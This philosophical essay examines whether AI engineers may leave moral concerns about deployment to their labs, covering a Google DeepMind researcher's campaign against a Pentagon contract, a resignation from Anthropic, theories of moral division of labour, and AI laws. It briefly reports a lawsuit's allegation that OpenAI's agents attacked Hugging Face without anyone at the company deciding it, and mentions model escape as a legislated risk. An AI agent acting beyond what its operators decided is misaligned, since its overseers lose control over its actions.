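Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried nearly all of these steps in the first half of 2026. After Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in January, he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's immigration agency. He wrote to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, asking them to stop the sales, and got no reply. In February the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contract terms against lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner then tried to keep Google from accepting a contract for "all lawful use".

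Turner addressed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. More than 250 colleagues signed the petition. Turner also spent vacation days writing a 25-page proposal with contract terms that Google could offer instead. The terms would bar Google's AI from systems that attacked targets without appropriate human control over each attack, except for missile defence. They would also bar governments from using it to sift bulk data for intelligence on people they weren't already investigating. Seven senior employees, two of them from the cloud business, would review military contracts. Executives could overrule them, but Google's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report.

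Senior managers kept telling Turner not to worry, because the leadership cared about these issues too and would never sign such a deal. Someone who accepted the builder's claim would have trusted them, since the decision was theirs. After thinking about it, Turner wrote a memo explaining that he didn't trust the leadership because Google had many government contracts and an antitrust case to worry about, and had given way before when less was at stake. Dean didn't take up the idea of leading the review group. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment from them.

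In late April the press reported that Google had signed the contract, which let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides stated that they did not intend the AI to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google got no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Turner considered the statement unenforceable, and he resigned without another job.

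He had been right to doubt the managers' assurances. The case is less clear evidence of how Google generally makes such decisions. Turner leaves most private conversations out of his account and warns that readers can't check his descriptions of them. He also quotes a Bloomberg report that Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. So at least one internal check could stop a project, even though this contract went ahead.

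His campaign may have had some effect before it failed. He recruited 8 of the 18 Google DeepMind employees who signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and he encouraged Dean to sign as well. The New York Times later reported that these signatures had made some officials warier of relying on Google.

In a part of his essay called "Breaking free of roles", Turner describes his picture of the responsible research scientist, who posts a tweet, sends his manager a worried message and doesn't write to chief executives uninvited. His anger over Pretti's death got him past it. The role didn't permit him to do harm, but it limited how much he thought he should object. By that standard, he could have stopped after the first email with a clear conscience. The limit seems to have come from habit and fear of looking presumptuous, and nothing he says suggests that his contract or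 any professional code set it so low.

Turner wrote the proposal in his own time, asked signatories not to share the petition outside the company and refused to talk to journalists during the campaign. This is close to what Luban recommends, since Turner kept the rules his colleagues relied on and disregarded only the expectation that he would leave the matter to his superiors.

### Hassabis on principles and the seat at the table

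Turner quotes an interview with Hassabis. The interviewer reminded him that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to use the technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis didn't think he had. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could assume any longer that democratic values would win, and that companies needed to work with governments. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added. He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

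In the book *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis looks back on his failed attempt to give DeepMind a governance structure that didn't depend on trusting Google. He had come to think that a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis, and that anyone writing strict rules years in advance would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided to earn trust inside Google so that he would have a say when a safety question came up.

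Turner replies that a principle is something a person commits to in advance, so that he can't talk himself out of it later. The 2018 principles named things Google would not do. Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 post that announced the change, so he could hardly say that nothing had changed. Turner thinks a person with a seat at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares, friendships and a self-image to protect. He asks when such a person would ever secure a binding term if they couldn't secure one in this contract.

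Hassabis has a point about strict rules, and Turner's own proposal allowed exceptions and a way to retire its standards. But a promise to weigh benefits against harms leaves the decision open, and Rawls holds that promises are meant to prevent this. An engineer who wants to leave military questions to her executives needs to know beforehand what they will refuse, and she learns very little about that from a promise to think carefully. Turner adds that Google couldn't weigh benefits and harms properly under this contract, because the Pentagon wouldn't tell it what the AI was doing.

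It is harder to judge how much Hassabis achieved by having a say in Google's decisions. Turner thinks the terms were near the worst he could imagine, but admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Nobody outside the negotiations can say what Google would have signed without him. The contract is some evidence that he had little influence on the issue of autonomous weapons, on which he too had signed the 2018 public pledge.

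### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Turner objected to one contract, whereas Coxon objected to the whole race to build more capable models. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as sharply as Anthropic, so those shares give no obvious reason to doubt his sincerity.

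Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He is like a lawyer who leaves her firm because she expects its next case to be a disaster, though the firm has done nothing improper so far. Her expectation is weaker ground for accusing the firm of misconduct, but it could be an excellent reason not to help with the case.

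The researcher's resignation announcement reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, some OpenAI engineers who have not read his post might be able to plead ignorance, but engineers at Anthropic would have to defend the work itself.

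Coxon ended by asking other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" (quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*) or use the moment to call for different conditions. An engineer who says that others decide deployment has not necessarily put her head down, since she may have argued hard and lost. But if she has never asked how they decide, it is fair to ask her Coxon's question.

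Moral activism doesn't settle whether he had to leave. Hubinger publicly agreed with him but stayed. Nolan reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Few lawyers would say anything comparable about a client. Hubinger may be wrong to stay, but he isn't relying on nonaccountability, since he has told the public what he thinks the danger is and why he works there anyway.

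### Engineers' politics and accountable decisions

If engineers act on their consciences, they may impose political views that nobody voted for. Pepper had this worry about lawyers, and it is at least as serious here, because a few companies make the leading models and a few people in each are very hard to replace. Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, so he thought of recruiting ten stars, and then decided that Dean alone might be enough. If Dean had threatened to resign and Google had backed down, one man would have decided, on the basis of his conscience, what Google would sell to an elected government.

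Turner told the executives that his concern was "not about politics" and that he did not object to Google working for lawful administrations of either party. But he was also asking them to accept that immigration officers had gone far beyond their legal mandate, which many American voters would deny. One reader of his essay doubted that the evidence could persuade a Republican that Google's support for the agency did more harm than good. An engineer with the opposite politics might campaign just as sincerely for Google to help with deportations, and any rule that allows Turner's campaign has to allow hers too.

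Under one such rule, which seems reasonable, engineers may argue openly, decline work and leave, while the company decides what to sell and the government decides what the law allows. A company that turns down a contract doesn't overrule the government, which can buy from someone else. Turner expected the Pentagon to refuse his terms, and he thought Google should then have turned down the deal. His proposal also gave Congress a limited role. If Congress passed substantial laws on these uses of AI, the chief scientist and the review group could retire the standards, but they could also decide to keep them.

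Secret resistance is much harder to defend. Another reader suggested that Google might sign and then feign incompetence to avoid delivering, as he said Bulgaria had done with some of its agreements with Nazi Germany. Turner agreed that this is often a smart strategy, though he didn't think Google could use it or that its leaders wanted to try. Secret resistance may well be right against a government bent on mass murder. But in an ordinary political dispute, an engineer who secretly made a model fail would be taking a decision away from everyone else, and nobody could answer her arguments or correct her mistakes.

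The objection also assumes that if the engineer keeps quiet, someone accountable will decide. That is partly true of a military contract, since voters can remove a government, although Turner points out that lawmakers didn't write the surveillance laws with AI in mind. It is much less true of a decision to train a more powerful model. Voters didn't choose the executives of Anthropic or OpenAI, so an engineer who defers to them defers to people with no more public authority than she has. This was part of Coxon's complaint when he wrote that such a great gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Such a ban would need governments or an agreement among the labs, so he was asking for more people to have a say.

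Mittelstadt thought it unacceptable for the protection of the public's vital interests to depend on developers' personal convictions. Turner watched people he admired stay silent and similarly concluded that society can't rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm. Both have good reason to want binding rules, but until those exist, an engineer who sets her convictions aside removes one of the few protections the public has.

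## When people may leave moral concerns to others

A person can sometimes set a moral concern aside because another person or institution is looking after it. A baker who charges the going price for bread doesn't have to ask which of his customers are poor, as long as taxes and benefits leave them all able to buy it. Philosophers call this a moral division of labour. It is probably the best philosophical support for the argument that "others decide deployment", although the philosophers who developed the idea were mostly thinking about what a just society owes its poorer members.

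### Just institutions and private choices

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed principles for a society's "basic structure", meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions. The best known is the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only when they benefit the worst off as much as possible. Rawls didn't expect people to apply it whenever they hired a gardener or asked for a raise. Halliday (2013), in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, quotes his warning that principles for institutions "must not be confused with the principles which apply to individuals".

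Cheng (2020) explains that Rawls thought institutions needed their own principles because they shape people's prospects and characters more deeply than any single bargain does, and because individually fair bargains can still have an unfair result. Suppose the farmers in a valley sell their fields freely and for good prices, and after fifty years one family owns almost everything. Everyone else's children then have to accept whatever terms that family offers. No buyer or seller could have prevented this alone, but an inheritance tax might have. Rawls thought that when such institutions are working, people may pursue their own aims "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system" the necessary rules are in force.

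They can't be secure in that knowledge if the rules aren't in force. Rawls also thought individuals have a natural duty, one they have without agreeing to it, to support just institutions and help establish those that are missing. So someone who leaves inequality to the tax system shouldn't cheat on her taxes.

In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Thomas Nagel traced the division to a conflict within each person. People care most about their own lives and families, but they can also see that strangers' lives matter just as much. Institutions can look after strangers, for instance by paying for their hospitals, which leaves people freer to attend to their own lives and families. Daniel Cohen (1993), in a review also titled *Equality and Partiality*, points out that these institutions depend on the support of the people they relieve, a difficulty Nagel took seriously. Nagel feared that democratic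 politics encourages people to use the state for private ends. If everyone leaves poverty to the government and then votes for lower taxes, nobody is looking after the poor. Similarly, engineers who leave danger to a review team can't reasonably press management to overrule the team whenever it delays a launch.

Some critics suspected that the division of moral labour was an excuse for selfishness. In *The Division of Moral Labour* (2005), a two-part symposium with Véronique Munoz-Dardé, Samuel Scheffler held instead that the division is a strategy for accommodating diverse values and "not an apology for economic self-interest". As Cheng explains his view, the values of personal life, such as loyalty to a friend, and those of politics, such as equality, are both real, and neither derives from the other. Institutions uphold the political values so that people can live by the personal ones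 without neglecting justice.

In *Equality and Division*, Munoz-Dardé (2005) doubted that equality is valuable in itself. If she is right, people could agree to leave equality to the state and still disagree about what the state should do. Similarly, an engineer and her company's board may both say that safety is the board's concern, while she means preventing a catastrophe and the board means avoiding lawsuits.

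### Murphy's objection, and some replies

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it absurd to leave equality entirely to institutions. A surgeon who could live very well on half her pay might cut her hours whenever taxes rise. She would be obeying every rule of a just society, yet its poorest members would be better off if she cared about them when deciding how much to work. Cohen wanted people to share an egalitarian ethos that would guide such choices. In his Gifford Lectures, he also argued that Rawls could not confine justice to institutions and still claim that his theory delivered fraternity.

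Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, made the objection more general. He defended monism, the view that the fundamental principles for designing institutions are also principles for personal conduct. He attributed to Rawls the opposing view, dualism, which holds that the two need different fundamental principles. Murphy accepted that institutions are often a convenient way to share the work of securing justice. But if they are only a means, a person should use whatever means works best, and when institutions are failing she may do more good directly than by campaigning to reform them. If a town's relief office has closed, for example, it would be odd to say that justice requires a resident with plenty of food only to write to her representative, and not to share the food.

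Scheffler would reply that personal life has its own values, so people needn't consult principles of justice in every choice. Cheng thinks this reply fails against Cohen, who also believed in many irreducible values. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, defends dualism only on the condition that its supporters emphasise personal conduct as well as institutions. *Monism, dualism, and supervenience* (2018) criticises both sides, arguing that Nagel doesn't explain why individuals are exempt from securing justice and that Murphy doesn't explain how principles of justice could apply to one person.

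Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, points out that no single person can secure everybody's share of a society's resources, because the result depends on what millions of others do. On Valentini's view, the resident with the larder has a duty of justice to support reform, while her duty to share her food is one of beneficence, the general duty to help people in need. The hungry could demand that she support reform, but not that she share her food.

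For the pretraining engineer, the two camps differ less than this suggests. Both let her rely on an institution that works. If the institution fails, Murphy would say the concern had been hers all along, while a Rawlsian would say she must at least help to repair it. Their dispute is also mainly about how much good people must do, so it does not show that someone may cause harm because an institution has undertaken to look after the victims.

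### How officials divide the work

Nagel's *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978) applied the idea to people who hold office. He observed that those who commit crimes on behalf of a state seem to have "a slippery moral surface", so that blame doesn't stick to them as it would to a private criminal. He thought there was some truth behind this, because public institutions may do things that individuals may not. A poor man who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint commits robbery, but a government may, within proper limits, tax the rich man under threat of prison and give the money to the poor man. The government acts impersonally through an institution designed for the purpose, and elections and constitutional rights restrain it.

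Nagel saw an "ethical division of labor" within government. Legislators can concentrate on results partly because courts protect individual rights. If the courts lost their power to strike down laws, legislators would have to worry about rights themselves. A legislator who looks only at her own job may miss this and come to think that rights don't matter in public life. Like Applbaum, Nagel denied that a promise to serve a particular group relaxes the ordinary prohibitions on harming people.

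One of Nagel's examples is Elliot Richardson, Richard Nixon's defence secretary during a bombing campaign in Cambodia that Nagel calls completely illegal. Richardson later became attorney general and won wide praise for resigning rather than fire the prosecutor demanding Nixon's White House tapes. Nagel thought his sense of honour was "highly selective". Richardson evidently knew how to refuse, but he did so over an abuse of legal procedure and not over the bombing.

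Nagel allowed that an institution's defects can reduce an official's personal responsibility, but this excuse weakens as the official gains power and independence. It is therefore weaker for a chief scientist than for a junior engineer. Nagel was writing chiefly about states. He extended his account to some degree to universities, political parties and charities, but didn't mention companies that sell a product. Whether a frontier lab has the right to make such decisions is a separate question.

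### Five conditions for relying on someone else

Suppose a hospital doctor prescribes a drug and leaves it to the pharmacist to catch dangerous combinations. This is sensible because the pharmacist knows more about them, but only if the pharmacist really is protecting the patient. The requirement that Rawls's rules be in force, and that Nagel's legislators have courts behind them, becomes a set of conditions when one person relies on another:

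1. the other person has the task of dealing with the concern;
2. she has the competence to do it;
3. she has the information she needs;
4. she has the power to act on her judgment;
5. the person relying on her has no strong evidence that the check is failing.

The first four conditions are necessary because the patient is unprotected if any is missing. Even a brilliant pharmacist won't protect the patient if she thinks the doctor has already checked, if nobody has told her what else the patient takes, or if she must dispense whatever the doctor orders. The fifth condition is about the doctor, who may presume that the pharmacy does its job until he has reason to think otherwise. He can't inspect it every morning, and dividing the work would save no effort if he had to.

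He should give up that presumption more readily when the stakes are higher. One missed drug combination among thousands of prescriptions is no reason to distrust a pharmacist, but it might be one if the next mistake could kill everyone on the ward. He also can't satisfy the fifth condition by refusing to read incident reports. And if the pharmacy is new and has never dealt with a hard case, he can learn very little from the absence of known failures.

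When a condition fails, the person who handed over the concern is responsible for it again, and what she should do depends on which condition failed. If nobody has the task, she should get someone to take it on and do what checking she can in the meantime. If the reviewer is incompetent, he needs help or a replacement, and until then his approval doesn't resolve the concern. Missing information is often the easiest to fix, because she may have it herself. An engineer who discovers that a change in training makes a model harder to monitor should tell the people who decide on its release. If secrecy rules stop her, she can't keep assuming they know.

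A reviewer's lack of power is harder to remedy. Better evidence does little good if the reviewer can't stop anything, so the engineer has to take it to someone who can. If that person won't act, or if the engineer has strong evidence that the whole check is failing, she can no longer use the check as a reason to carry on and may have to withhold her own work. In extreme cases, when officials find that their orders amount to judicial murder or a war of aggression, Nagel thought there was "no substitute for refusal and, if possible, resistance".

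People don't necessarily have to make up for colleagues who fail to do their share. Valentini imagines a university that owes its students a reform, where 70 per cent of the staff support the reform and the rest do nothing. She argues that the students can complain about the 30 per cent but can't demand that the others do extra work to compensate, unless covering for colleagues is already part of the job. She also thinks that justice no longer requires people to do their share of a reform when others' inaction will clearly make that share pointless, although beneficence may then require more of them.

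An engineer could use this argument to explain why she doesn't spend her evenings running the safety team's tests, but it wouldn't excuse her if her own work made the danger worse. Valentini discusses how much people must contribute to a good result, whereas the engineer is contributing to a possible harm. Even if other people fail to prevent that harm, there is still a point in her no longer adding to it.

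### Three reviewers, or one

An example with invented figures illustrates how much a group can lose when its members rely on one another. Suppose three reviewers examine every proposed release, any of them can stop it, and each catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. If they judge independently, a dangerous release gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

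Now suppose two of the reviewers are busy and sign whatever the third has signed. Then 10 per cent of dangerous releases get through. Every release still has three signatures, so an outsider who counted them couldn't tell that only one person had checked it. The two who stopped checking may even have thought they were right to be modest about their abilities.

Independent effort is not enough if the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous releases are invisible to all three, perhaps because they use the same tests, and that they catch the rest as before. The share that gets through is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 51 in a thousand, and 50 of those are the invisible ones. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind could never bring the number below 50. But a fourth reviewer with different methods, who spotted only half of the invisible cases and nothing else,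 would bring it down to about 26. An engineer who has worked on the model may help in the same way, by telling the reviewers about a problem that their tests would miss.

### Handing over a task and giving up concern

Surgeons commonly have a nurse count the swabs so that none stays inside the patient. A good surgeon specialises in his own task but still cares about the result, so he doesn't close the wound if he hears that a swab is missing, and he asks for another count if he notices that the nurse was distracted. A bad surgeon no longer cares about the result and says that counting isn't his job. On most days they behave identically, because the count is right.

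To find out which of these she has done, a person can ask herself how she would act if she learned that the check had failed. If she would carry on as before, she has stopped caring about the result, or at least stopped acting as if she cared. Scheffler's defence doesn't cover her, because his division is meant to ensure that people and institutions together look after all the values that matter, and someone who doesn't mind whether anybody is looking after one of them isn't taking part in it.

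The pretraining engineer can keep her moral concerns and still spend nearly all of her week on training methods, as the surgeon spends nearly all of his on surgery. She should know who receives her results and whether those people could stop a release, and she should occasionally ask what became of a warning she gave. She needs to ask in order to learn whether the checks inside frontier labs would satisfy her.

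### The case for deference

An engineer who cares about the result may have good reason to accept a decision she thinks is wrong. In *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, an outline of a paper in progress, Nguyen and Bailey (2025) suggest that differences in moral temperament may be an advantage. A group that includes both a warrior for justice and someone kind and quick to sympathise may be more likely to reach the right moral answer and better at acting on it. If so, a member who overrides the group whenever its decision goes against her own temperament will deprive it of some of that advantage.

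Someone who acts alone on a moral concern may lack information that others have. A juror who looks up the defendant online may find something true and important, but the lawyers can't challenge or explain it because they don't know she has read it. An engineer who sees one alarming test result may not know that another team traced it to a fault in the test. She could then do serious damage by deleting the model or leaking the result to a newspaper.

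Suppose half of the projects reviewed are dangerous. The engineer judges 70 per cent of projects correctly, and a review panel that has read her report judges 90 per cent correctly. Each is as accurate on dangerous projects as on safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. When the engineer thinks a project is dangerous and the panel thinks it is safe, the panel is right about 79 per cent of the time, so if she always overrode it in such cases, she would usually be mistaken.

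What she should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the two may not be equally bad. If going ahead with a dangerous project is more than about four times as bad as stopping a safe one, a 21 per cent chance that she is right is enough to justify stopping. A catastrophe would be far more than four times as bad as a delay. But a sensible panel would have allowed for this by approving only projects it was very confident about, in which case its approval is better evidence of safety than the figures suggest. So she needs to find out how cautious the panel is as well as how often it is right.

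Giving everyone the power to stop a project also makes it more likely that safe projects will be blocked. If a hundred engineers each had a veto, and each independently objected by mistake to 1 per cent of safe projects, together they would block about 63 per cent of safe projects. The three reviewers have the same problem on a smaller scale. So most people in an organisation will sometimes have to accept decisions they disagree with.

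This kind of deference applies to the final decision, and only if the five conditions hold. It strengthens the case against secretly sabotaging a project, but it is a weak argument against refusing to work on one, because the project can go ahead without her. It also gives her no reason to keep quiet, because the panel relies on reports like hers to judge well.

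## Whether frontier labs have the legitimacy that role permissions need

A review panel can be expert and cautious and still have no right to make the decision. Suppose a quarry owner wants to blast near a village. His engineers calculate a small chance that the blast will bring down a house, and he decides, after careful thought, that the stone is worth the risk. The villagers could accept every figure and still object that he had no right to impose the risk on them. A worker who lights the fuse and says that others decide where to blast is relying on the decision of people who may be competent but lack the legitimacy to make it.

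A lab's legitimacy matters most to an engineer who thinks the lab has decided wrongly. She can't defend the decision on its merits, so she needs another reason to carry it out. Wendel argues that lawyers have such a reason in the authority of law, which settles disagreements for a whole society. It is much less clear that a company's executives can give her one.

### The jailer who knows better

David Estlund (2007), in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, argues that people can be right to carry out a decision they know is mistaken. He imagines a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best. Jason could let the prisoner slip away without anyone suspecting him, but Estlund thinks Jason must lock him up.

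Estlund gives a milder example for readers who doubt this. A court sentences a man to twenty years for embezzling a thousand dollars, when anything over five would be indefensible. Few people think the jailer should quietly release him after five years, even though keeping him for the other fifteen means knowingly punishing someone who no longer deserves it.

Estlund extends the argument to an executioner in Texas, and then to soldiers whose democratic government has sent them into an unjust war. The people the soldiers kill are wronged, but the wrong may be the government's and not the soldiers'. Under Estlund's test, the honest mistake standard, the order must come from an honest, competent and legally legitimate effort to inflict the harm only if it is just. Sanson, the executioner of Paris, fails this test because the regimes he served often killed people for political convenience.

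Even a good procedure does not make every order binding. Jason should first contest the sentence if he can, and he may resign with due notice. No court could oblige him to boil a prisoner in oil. Estlund allows authorities a "range of error", but an order is not binding if it is not even close to what would be just on the facts as the authority sees them, or if the authority's view of the facts is not even close to reasonable.

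The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2007) holds that most soldiers who fight in unjust wars act wrongly, though many have excuses that reduce or remove their blame. He also denies that any institution, however just, could make it permissible to execute someone known to be innocent. Estlund replies that McMahan must either accept that Jason's prisoner should be freed too or explain why execution is different from imprisonment. If McMahan is right, an engineer who carries out a lab's gravely mistaken decision may have an excuse, but the lab's authority doesn't justify what she does.

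### What the procedure must be like

To show what a trial contributes, Estlund imagines replacing it with a vote in which citizens choose whom to imprison for any reason they like, such as a family feud or a business rivalry. Everyone gets one vote, including the defendant, so the procedure is fair in a way. But the jailer can no longer say that the question of guilt is being looked after elsewhere. "It is not being looked after anywhere," Estlund writes. A procedure gives the jailer a reason to defer only if it is designed to find the right answer and has some tendency to succeed.

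Estlund thinks the counterpart of a trial for war is open and often adversarial democratic debate. He rejects rule by the wise, even though some people surely are wiser than others, because reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. His warning signs include restricted debate, official deception and a serious imbalance of power in favour of those more eager for war. He also wants the public to hear from soldiers, who may know things that bear on whether a war is just.

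The builder's claim is much like what Jason says about his prisoner. A serious safety review at a lab does better than Estlund's vote, since the reviewers are at least trying to find out whether a model is dangerous. But much of their debate is confidential, and the executives who make the final decision stand to gain from going ahead. Executives who say they should decide because they understand the technology best are also appealing to their own wisdom. Estlund doesn't accept such wisdom as a basis for authority over people who may reasonably doubt it.

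The comparison with soldiers raises another difficulty. Jason's prisoner is subject to the courts that convicted him, and those courts also protect him. The enemy in an unjust war never had that relationship with the government that ordered the attack. In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Massimo Renzo (2025) treats this as one reason orders to fight are especially hard to justify, though he defends a duty to obey some of them. Almost everyone a frontier model could harm is in the enemy's position, since the lab has no authority over them and they have no say in what it does.

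Estlund has since made clear, in *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), that a grave enough harm can cancel authority. He says that nobody should accept a duty to obey in the case of a soldier whose obedience would contribute to the imminent collapse of civilisation. He also limits his defence of obedience to cases where the authority has taken account of all the significant evidence the soldier has. The pretraining engineer fears a harm of this size but thinks it only possible. Estlund doesn't say how likely the collapse would have to be before the soldier could refuse, but it would be strange if a one in ten chance made no difference.

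### Applbaum on the right to rule

Applbaum, who doubts that institutions can create permissions to harm, later wrote *Legitimacy*, a book on what gives a government the right to rule. According to David Lefkowitz's review of the same title, Applbaum holds that a legitimate government must protect its citizens' freedom over time and count them as members of the group that governs. It must also be a "free group agent", able to consider reasons, make a decision and carry it out without being dominated by anyone else.

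In *Legitimacy*, Applbaum (2019) derives three principles for democracies. Citizens need a full and equal set of basic liberties, and they need an equal say in choosing who governs. A government's actions must reflect its decisions, and its decisions must reflect its reasons. Applbaum calls the failure of this third principle "wantonism", rule by people too incoherent or inconstant to govern themselves, and considers it the greatest present threat to established democracies.

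A frontier lab fails the second principle if its decisions count as governing the public, because the public doesn't choose its executives. A well-run company could satisfy the third better than many governments do. But according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the labs, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company deciding that they should, and the company took days to find out. A company that can't reliably make its systems carry out its decisions is something like a wanton government.

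Applbaum also rejects most philosophers' view that a right to rule implies a duty to obey. He thinks legitimacy is a moral power to change people's situation, for instance by imposing legal duties and enforcing them, which needn't make disobedience wrong. A driver who goes five miles an hour over the limit on an empty road may wrong no one, but she has no complaint if the police fine her. Lefkowitz objects that this seems to leave citizens with only a prudential reason to follow the law. Mikalsen (2024), in *Political Legitimacy*, argues that nobody can say what legitimacy implies without first giving the moral argument for the right to rule.

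If Applbaum is right, a legitimate lab could reassign or dismiss the engineer for refusing a task, and perhaps she would have no grounds for complaint. But she would still have to decide for herself whether doing the task was wrong.

But his view may help the lab in another way. A legitimate government can remove a legal protection, and people who then lose out can't complain that it has abused its power, even when others take advantage of the change. So if a legislature properly decided to let labs impose a certain risk, the lab would not need its own right to rule. It could borrow legitimacy from the public, much as the quarry owner could if the village council had examined and approved his plan.

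### What the law permits

Until recently, labs could say only that no law stopped them. That is weak evidence of public approval, because a legislature that has never considered a risk hasn't decided to allow it. California's legislature has now considered catastrophic risks from AI. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert help with biological weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control.

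Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. They must describe how they review these risks when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But no official has to approve a model, and the act sets no level of risk at which a lab must stop. A lab may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

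California's elected legislature looked at the danger and chose to leave these decisions to the labs, which gives a defender of role permissions some support. But the legislators also wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same sentence. If the legislators were relying on the lab to be careful, an engineer can't treat these laws as a substitute for her lab's care.

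New York comes closer to issuing licences. New York State's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the act covers companies with annual revenue over 500 million dollars and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also reports fines of up to one million dollars for a violation and three million for repeated ones. A filed statement doesn't mean that the state has found the model safe or approved its release.

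Even the labs' legal permission is in dispute. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The groups rely on California's law against unfair competition. The practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, and as of 13 November no court had ruled on the allegations (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

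If the nonprofits win, the labs will lose their most basic defence for the work in question. If the nonprofits lose, it may be because the judge thinks a law about business practices is the wrong one for this case, which would not show that the labs are entitled to endanger the public. Four days after the nonprofits sued, California itself sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), although the state had left these decisions to developers.

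At most, legal permission could authorise a lab to compete, sell its models and impose the modest risks that societies accept from other industries. That permission would cover only people who live under the law and had a fair say in making it, so California's voters can't consent to a danger on behalf of a hospital patient in Portugal.

### Customers and shareholders

A customer who buys a model agrees to the lab's terms and accepts some risk to herself, but her agreement doesn't cover people who never used it. Millions of sales are good evidence that buyers find the model useful, which gives engineers a reason to keep it running. But buyers choose a model for whatever reasons they like, as the citizens did in Estlund's vote, so together they judge its price and quality rather than its safety for strangers.

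Caution may even lose a lab customers. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jasper Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

Shareholders own the company, and through the directors they authorise managers to spend its money and direct its staff. Most of the engineer's everyday duties to her employer come from this arrangement. But shareholders can stake only what belongs to them. If the company causes more damage than it can pay for, they lose their investment and other people bear the rest.

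Frontier labs may face losses of that size. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Someone who invests anyway can't accept that risk on behalf of people who would never be compensated.

### A good purpose and the public's consent

A public-benefit purpose like Anthropic's improves on this, because directors can cite it if investors complain about a delay, and engineers can ask whether a project serves it. But the company's founders chose the purpose, and its own directors interpret it. Similarly, if the quarry owner swore to run the quarry for the village's good, the villagers could hold him to it, but they still wouldn't have put him in charge.

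William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, saw where the opposite view can lead. He recalled in 2024 that the company had drafted a framework for dangerous models that didn't say whether it would release a model in the most severe risk category. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether he wouldn't want OpenAI to release such a model if the company thought that was right. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to, and he credits the company with making one. The executive's question made him think about who was entitled to make such decisions, and he later resigned.

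He answered that people making high-risk decisions should "seek as broad and legitimate authority" for them as circumstances allow, and should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. The first principle is useful because it applies even when no ideal authority exists. A lab that can't create a world parliament can still ask a regulator before it acts, publish its reasons or help to build a public body that could overrule it. Saunders criticised Anthropic for persuading California legislators to drop a new state agency from an earlier AI bill. Anthropic had argued that the agency's mandate was too vague and that it might harm developers. That could be a fair criticism of one proposal, but a lab that helps to defeat a public check without supporting a better one can't then use the lack of a public authority as an excuse.

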